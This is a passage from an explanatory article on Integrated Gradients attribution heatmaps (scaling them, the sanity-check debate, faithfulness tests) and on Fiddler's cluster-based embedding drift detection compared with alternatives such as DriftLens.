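Each attribution in the weak map is a thousandth of the corresponding one in the strong map, but scaling the maps separately gives them identical colors. Scaling them together correctly makes the weak map almost uniform. An attribution of zero is at 0.20 on this joint scale, so the software also has to put white at 0.20. If it puts white at the midpoint, patches with no influence will look negative.

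The random models' eagle and magpie heatmaps also looked alike when scaled separately, but joint scaling brought out differences. For example, one random model's eagle heatmap showed the edges of the eagle's head, while its magpie heatmap did not. The trained model's heatmaps looked very different from the random ones and did not trace the edges of objects. They were also easier to interpret with joint scaling.

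Fiddler sees a drawback when there are more than two classes, because users would have to compare heatmaps in pairs, with ten pairs for five classes. Using one scale for all five heatmaps would avoid that, but a single very strong class could then make the others fade to white.

Fiddler also drew a box by hand around each bird and added up the attributions inside each box. It reports that the sums were negligible for the random model and much larger for the trained model, where each bird's box counted against the other bird's class.

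The contrast in size is partly automatic, because a random network with 1,000 classes, for instance, would give each class a probability of about 0.1% for both the photograph and the gray image, leaving IG almost nothing to distribute. The signs of the box sums are more informative. The trained model gave "magpie" less than 1%, so that heatmap's total must be small, but the box sums show that the eagle lowered the magpie score. The sizes of the sums are harder to compare between birds, since the eagle's box covers about 2,000 pixels and the magpie's about 600.

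From this work Fiddler draws several cautions for users:

- Find out whether the software scaled the attributions, and how.
- Check the lowest and highest attributions and the sum over all pixels.
- Put two heatmaps on a common scale before comparing them.
- Remember that a heatmap shows which regions influenced the prediction but not why.
- Look at the numbers as well as the colors, which can bias the viewer.

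Fiddler wants explanation tools to disclose these display choices and let users change them. By that standard, a heatmap should come with at least its range and sum.

### The sanity-check dispute

The Swin study was also a reply to a well-known criticism. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A heatmap that stays the same after a network has lost everything it learned can't help anyone debug that network. Some popular methods failed the test outright, producing heatmaps that resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model.

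The result for IG was mixed. After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the heatmap for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape. The pixel ranking also stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the attributions. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original attributions fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

The IG formula explains both findings. With a black baseline, it multiplies the slopes by the image itself, so random slopes produce a noisy copy of the image and a viewer still sees a bird. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The handwritten digits remained visible in the IG heatmaps, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a genuine explanation.

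Two of IG's inventors had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). About 80% of a typical digit image is black. With a black baseline, IG assigns those pixels zero for any network, trained or not, which raises the correlation. Excluding those pixels, while still ignoring signs, lowered the correlation to about 0.4, roughly what multiplying the same image by random slopes produces. Including signs lowered it to zero. Sundararajan and Taly added that this didn't prove IG trustworthy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and also found a correlation near zero once the last layer was random.

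Fiddler's reply mixes a good argument with a weak one. Fiddler emphasizes that two random models produce similar heatmaps and concludes that it may be unfair to judge IG by random models. But the sanity check compares a trained model with a random one. Some similarity between two random networks' heatmaps is expected, because neither network has learned anything and IG multiplies both networks' gradients by the same image, so the similarity is little evidence either way. Fiddler also argues that IG is faithful to whichever model it explains, but this assumes what the check is supposed to test.

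The difference between the trained model and the random ones is the useful evidence, because it is the comparison the check requires, and it counts in IG's favor. But the evidence is weak. Fiddler shows one image and judges the heatmaps mostly by eye, although it says that other eagle and magpie images gave similar results. Signed correlations over several hundred images and more random models would be much stronger evidence.

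### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Even a method that passes the sanity check may highlight the wrong pixels. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, using models that flag AI-generated product photos. They blurred the regions each heatmap ranked highest and measured how much further the model's raw score fell than when they blurred regions at random. For the model they finally selected, IG beat random blurring by 0.119 on edited photos (95% interval 0.088 to 0.158). A much slower method, which covers up one region at a time, beat it by 0.176. IG's usefulness depended on the model, since none of the 17 methods beat random blurring for an earlier model that called 96 of 100 edited photos real.

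The IG heatmaps also did little to locate the edits. They got a precision score of 0.180, compared with 0.170 for a random map and 0.462 for a plain blob in the middle of the image. IG found pixels that affected the model's score, but a moderator looking at the heatmap would have learned little about where the forgery was.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including a Swin Transformer. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, the strongest IG pixel fell inside the object's box in 92% of 1,000 images. On the Swin model the figure was 66%, barely above the 61% for a random point. IG may still have been right about the Swin model, because a network may rely on things outside the object, as with the faucet and the sink. The researchers also ignored whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, so the strongest pixel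 may have been one that lowered it. Still, users of newer networks can't count on the tidy heatmaps that IG often gives for older ones.

Tests that hide pixels have a weakness too, because their results can depend on what replaces the pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine replacements and found that one standard test, which deletes the most important pixels first, depends too much on that choice to be reliable. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found the same problem with a breast MRI classifier, though IG was not among the seven methods they tested. When they painted regions black, the best heatmap scored 0.346 and a random one 0.355, where lower is better. When they made the network skip the regions instead, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. In a malignant case, most of the heatmaps highlighted the lesion, yet their scores differed widely.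 A team that tests IG on its own model should hide the pixels in at least two ways and include a random heatmap for comparison.

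## Finding what has changed in a stream of text or images

Attributions explain one prediction at a time, so no single heatmap can show whether this month's images as a whole differ from those the sonar model was trained on, perhaps because the survey has moved to rockier ground. To detect such drift, a team using the model has to compare the live images with the reference dataset.

In a table, software usually checks for change one column at a time. For example, it sorts incomes into ten ranges and compares the share of applicants in each range with the share in the reference dataset. Fiddler's *Monitoring Natural Language Processing and Computer Vision Models, Part 1* explains why this doesn't work for text and images. A team learns little from a change in one pixel, one keyword or one number in an embedding. If the 412th number had risen by 0.03 on average, nobody could say what that meant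 for the text. Sorting on all the numbers at once doesn't work either, because ten ranges for each of 1,536 numbers would give 10¹⁵³⁶ combinations, almost all of them empty.

Fiddler rejects the simpler method of averaging all the embeddings and measuring how far the average has moved, because the data can change a great deal while the average stays the same. Suppose half of a shop's reviews are angry and half delighted, and the two kinds have embeddings far apart. If every review became lukewarm, the average might hardly move. Even when it does move, the distance doesn't show which kinds of input have become more common.

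### From clusters to a drift value

Fiddler's solution is to let the reference data define the ranges:

1. Divide the reference embeddings into a chosen number of clusters with k-means. This standard algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster center, or centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.
2. Record the share of reference items in each cluster.
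3. Keep the centroids fixed and assign each live item to the nearest one.
4. Work out each cluster's share of the live items for a given period, such as a day.
5. Compare the two sets of shares with a standard measure of drift.

Users can send their own embeddings or have Fiddler generate them, according to Fiddler's *Detecting Drift in Multi-Dimensional ML and GenAI Model Data*. They can also monitor several table columns together as one vector.

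Suppose a company's support messages fall into three clusters, which turn out to be about billing, delivery and returns. Their shares in the reference dataset are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This week they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them:

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ), where mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ)/2

Here pₖ is cluster k's share of the reference data and qₖ its share of the live data. The midpoints are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. The terms of the first sum are 0.257 for billing, 0 for delivery and −0.161 for returns, which add up to 0.096. The second sum is also 0.096, because the live shares are the reference shares in reverse order. The divergence is therefore 0.096, and its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.31. Billing and returns each account for half of the divergence and delivery for none, so the calculation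 also identifies which clusters to inspect.

Fiddler uses "JSD" for both the distance and the divergence. Its *ML Metrics Reference* defines JSD as the distance, and its guide to monitoring data drift and the label on the product's drift table also refer to the distance. The glossary entry *Data Drift* defines it as the divergence. In the example, an alert set at 0.1 would go off if the software reports the distance, but not if it reports the divergence. A team that takes a threshold from an older Fiddler article or another tool should check which measure it was meant for.

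Fiddler also offers the population stability index (PSI), which has no upper limit and would be about 0.55 here. PSI becomes infinite if a cluster is empty in one of the two datasets, so Fiddler adds one to every count before calculating it.

### How many clusters, and how high a threshold

More clusters make the method more sensitive, since each covers a narrower range of inputs, but they also make the drift value noisier, because each contains fewer items. Fiddler's documentation suggests starting with three to eight clusters. The examples in *VectorFeature*, a reference page for Fiddler's Python client, use 10 and 15.

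Chance alone can produce a high drift value. With ten clusters, a very large reference dataset and only 100 live items a day, the distance would typically be about 0.12 even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 items a day, it would be about 0.012. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore cause false alarms on most days at the lower volume and almost none at the higher one. Fiddler advises users to balance sensitivity against false alarms but gives no rule for doing so. One way is to draw many samples of the usual daily size from normal data that was not used to fit the k-means clusters, calculate the drift value for each, and set the threshold above nearly all of them.

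### Tests with manufactured drift

*Monitoring Natural Language Processing and Computer Vision Models, Part 2* describes a test of the method on images. Fiddler trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, and took the embeddings from a layer near the network's output. It used the training images as the reference dataset and simulated three weeks of live data, with ordinary test images in the first week, blurred ones in the second and darkened ones in the third. Drift was negligible in the first week and rose in the second and again in the third, while the classifier's accuracy fell.

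This shows that the method can detect a severe fault without labels. The test was easy, though, because Fiddler altered all the images in the second and third weeks. A dirty lens on one camera out of twenty would affect only 5% of the images. The link with accuracy is also based on just three weeks and two kinds of damage. The embeddings came from the classifier itself, so changes in them are more likely to affect its predictions. Fiddler has found that some embeddings give early warnings, while those nearer a model's output follow its performance more closely.

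For text, Fiddler used 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of posts, and combined its topics into five groups: computers, items for sale, recreation, religion and science. The reference dataset was a sample of 2,500 posts from all five groups. The embeddings came from text-embedding-ada-002, OpenAI's newest embedding model at the time. Drift was low as long as the simulated live data included every group. It rose to around 0.5 when the posts came only from science and religion, and to 0.75 when they came only from religion, then fell when all the groups returned.

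Fiddler's article describes these values as distances, while the narrator of Fiddler's *Quicktour*, a video about the same data, refers to divergence. The article appears to be right. If the five groups are equally common in the reference dataset, the divergence for a religion-only period can't exceed about 0.61, apart from sampling noise, and the distance can't exceed 0.78, because the clusters can't separate religion from the rest better than the labels do. A value of 0.75 is therefore possible only for the distance, and it is close to the maximum, so the clusters captured nearly all of that change. For equal parts science and religion, the maximum distance is 0.63, and the reported value is further below it, possibly because some science posts shared clusters with posts about computers.

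In 2023, Fiddler's researchers ran a broader test with three text datasets and six kinds of embedding. Embeddings from large language models were generally more sensitive to drift than older kinds, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. Their findings about settings are more useful. Sensitivity improved with more clusters and longer embeddings, but the gains leveled off at 6 to 10 clusters and about 256 dimensions. This suggests that a team can often shorten its embeddings to save computing without losing much sensitivity.

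In most of these tests the researchers created the drift themselves, usually by changing the mix of known categories. Such drift suits a method that measures the mix of clusters. Real drift may be smaller, or may involve something that the reference dataset doesn't contain.

### A rise in drift among search queries

The same researchers also described a live deployment in which Fiddler monitored search queries. The reference dataset contained 500,000 queries, and the live data contained about 1.3 million. The drift value rose in the fifth week. Comparing the two histograms showed that one cluster had grown, and people who read the queries in it found gibberish and non-English text. They then traced the rise to a change in the data pipeline.

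The drift value showed only that something had changed and when. The histogram narrowed the search to one cluster, and the team read the queries to see what they had in common. Finding the cause required someone who knew the pipeline. Without the clusters, the team would have had to look for the odd queries among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

The case is better evidence than the simulations because nobody planted the fault. But the fault was easier to find because most of the odd queries ended up in the same cluster. If they had been spread across all the clusters in the usual proportions, the drift value would not have changed. One success also doesn't show how many alerts are false alarms, which a team would want to know before asking someone to investigate each one.

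### Tracing a rise to its cause

Users can run a similar search in Fiddler by selecting a point on the drift chart, which opens a panel showing how much each input has drifted. They can then compare the live and reference distributions for any input listed. Fiddler distinguishes between faults in the data pipeline, which the team can usually repair, and real changes in the world, which may call for retraining the model.

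For text, Fiddler labels each cluster with distinctive terms. Fiddler's *TextEmbedding* describes the method as TF-IDF, which gives a high score to words that are frequent in one group of texts and rare in the others. Fiddler's example has five clusters with five terms each. In the invented support example, "refund", "label" and "return" would identify the cluster that grew. The terms can mislead if a cluster is mixed, because they may describe only its largest part. They would also help little with gibberish, since random strings rarely repeat. Reading 20 or 30 randomly chosen messages from the cluster is a good check.

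Images have no words to count, so the user has to look at examples. Fiddler's *Embedding Visualization with UMAP* explains how to find them on a chart. UMAP reduces each embedding to a point in three dimensions and is meant to keep neighboring embeddings close together. By default, the chart colors live and reference items differently. The user can draw a loop around a group of points, see the items as cards and download them. A patch of live points with no reference points nearby may represent a new kind of input.

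In the 20 Newsgroups test, Fiddler made a two-dimensional UMAP plot of the reference posts and placed the live posts on it. Posts about science and religion landed mostly in the areas for those groups. A few reference posts lay far from the rest of their group. Fiddler suggested that either the reduction from 1,536 dimensions had misplaced them or the embedding model had found a real subgroup, but the plot alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

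UMAP does not produce a drift value either, as Fiddler acknowledges, and the patterns it draws can be false. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On some datasets, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run. On others, the picture was stable but wrong. For points drawn from a single smooth cloud, UMAP produced almost the same dense and sparse areas every time, although they reflected only random noise in the sample. Repeating the plot is therefore a useful but insufficient check. In their tests, adding 1% to 5% noise to the data before each run and then taking the median position of every point reduced such false patterns.

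UMAP can also pull similar items apart. *EmbedOR* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that UMAP placed some pairs of images far apart even though they were close in the original data. A gap between live and reference points on the chart is therefore a reason to read the items on both sides. The cluster shares are a better guide than the gap to how much has changed.

### Changes that the drift value misses

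Fiddler's clustering method may miss subtle changes that affect a model's performance. The documentation acknowledges this limitation, which follows from how the algorithm works, but the product page *Drive Business Impact With High-Performing Unstructured AI Models (NLP & CV)* advertises detection of "even the slightest distributional shifts".

Changes inside a cluster leave the histogram unchanged. If customers stop complaining about late parcels and start complaining about damaged ones, all the messages may still belong to the delivery cluster, in which case the drift value will be zero. According to Fiddler's current documentation, drift scores also reflect "centroid distances". This could help if it means that the score rises as items move within their cluster, but the documentation gives no formula, and the published algorithm uses the distances only to assign items to clusters.

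New kinds of input are a related problem, because the method assigns every live item to one of the old clusters. Suppose the reference dataset has five equal clusters and 5% of live items are unlike anything in it. If those items all fall in the same cluster, its share rises from 20% to 24% and the others fall to 19%. The Jensen-Shannon distance is then only about 0.04, which is easy to overlook. A team can guard against this by also tracking how far live items are from their nearest centroid. If 1% of reference items lie beyond a certain distance and 6% of live items do, the live data probably includes a new kind of input.

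DriftLens, a free alternative from the Polytechnic University of Turin, handles both problems differently. As described in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025), it shortens the embeddings and summarizes each set by its average and its covariance, which describes how the numbers spread and vary together. It then calculates the Fréchet distance between sets, which grows when either the average or the covariance changes, so it can detect changes that don't cross a cluster boundary. DriftLens does the same for each class the model predicts, so a user can see which predictions the drift affects most. It sets its thresholds by drawing 10,000 samples from data without drift and, by default, ignoring the highest 1% of the resulting distances.

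To explain an alert, DriftLens forms new clusters from the drifted data instead of reusing the old ones. In one test, the researchers trained a landscape classifier without any pictures of the sea and then added some to the live data. Among the images the model classified as glaciers, the new clusters separated the sea pictures from the real glaciers. Fixed centroids can separate them only if the reference dataset already contains a cluster for the sea.

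DriftLens outperformed four older statistical detectors in 15 of 17 tests. Most of the tests had drift in only 5% to 20% of the items, which is harder to detect than a whole week of replaced images, though the drift was again simulated. Fiddler's method was not among the four, so the results don't show which of the two is better. DriftLens cannot detect a change in the data's shape that preserves the average and the covariance, though a histogram of clusters might. Its distance also has no upper limit, which makes it harder to interpret than a value between 0 and 1.

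Neither method measures accuracy. In the 20 Newsgroups test, a classifier that was especially good at recognizing posts about religion would have done better than usual in the period with the highest drift. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs stay the same. If a website tightens its definition of a toxic comment, a classifier trained on the old definition will make more mistakes. Greco and colleagues point out that without labels for the new data, a method can detect only changes in the inputs, not changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

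Fiddler calls drift a "great proxy metric" for falling performance when labels arrive late, as with loans that may take years to default. It also roughly estimates how much each input's drift matters by multiplying the drift by the input's influence on the model's predictions. The estimate stays blank until the user uploads figures for that influence, and even drift that has a large effect on predictions doesn't necessarily make them wrong.

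People can often label text and images much sooner than a lender can learn whether a loan will default. When drift rises, a team can label a few hundred recent items and measure the model's accuracy on them directly. With 300 randomly chosen items and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious decline. Labeling extra items from the clusters that grew would show whether the mistakes are concentrated there.
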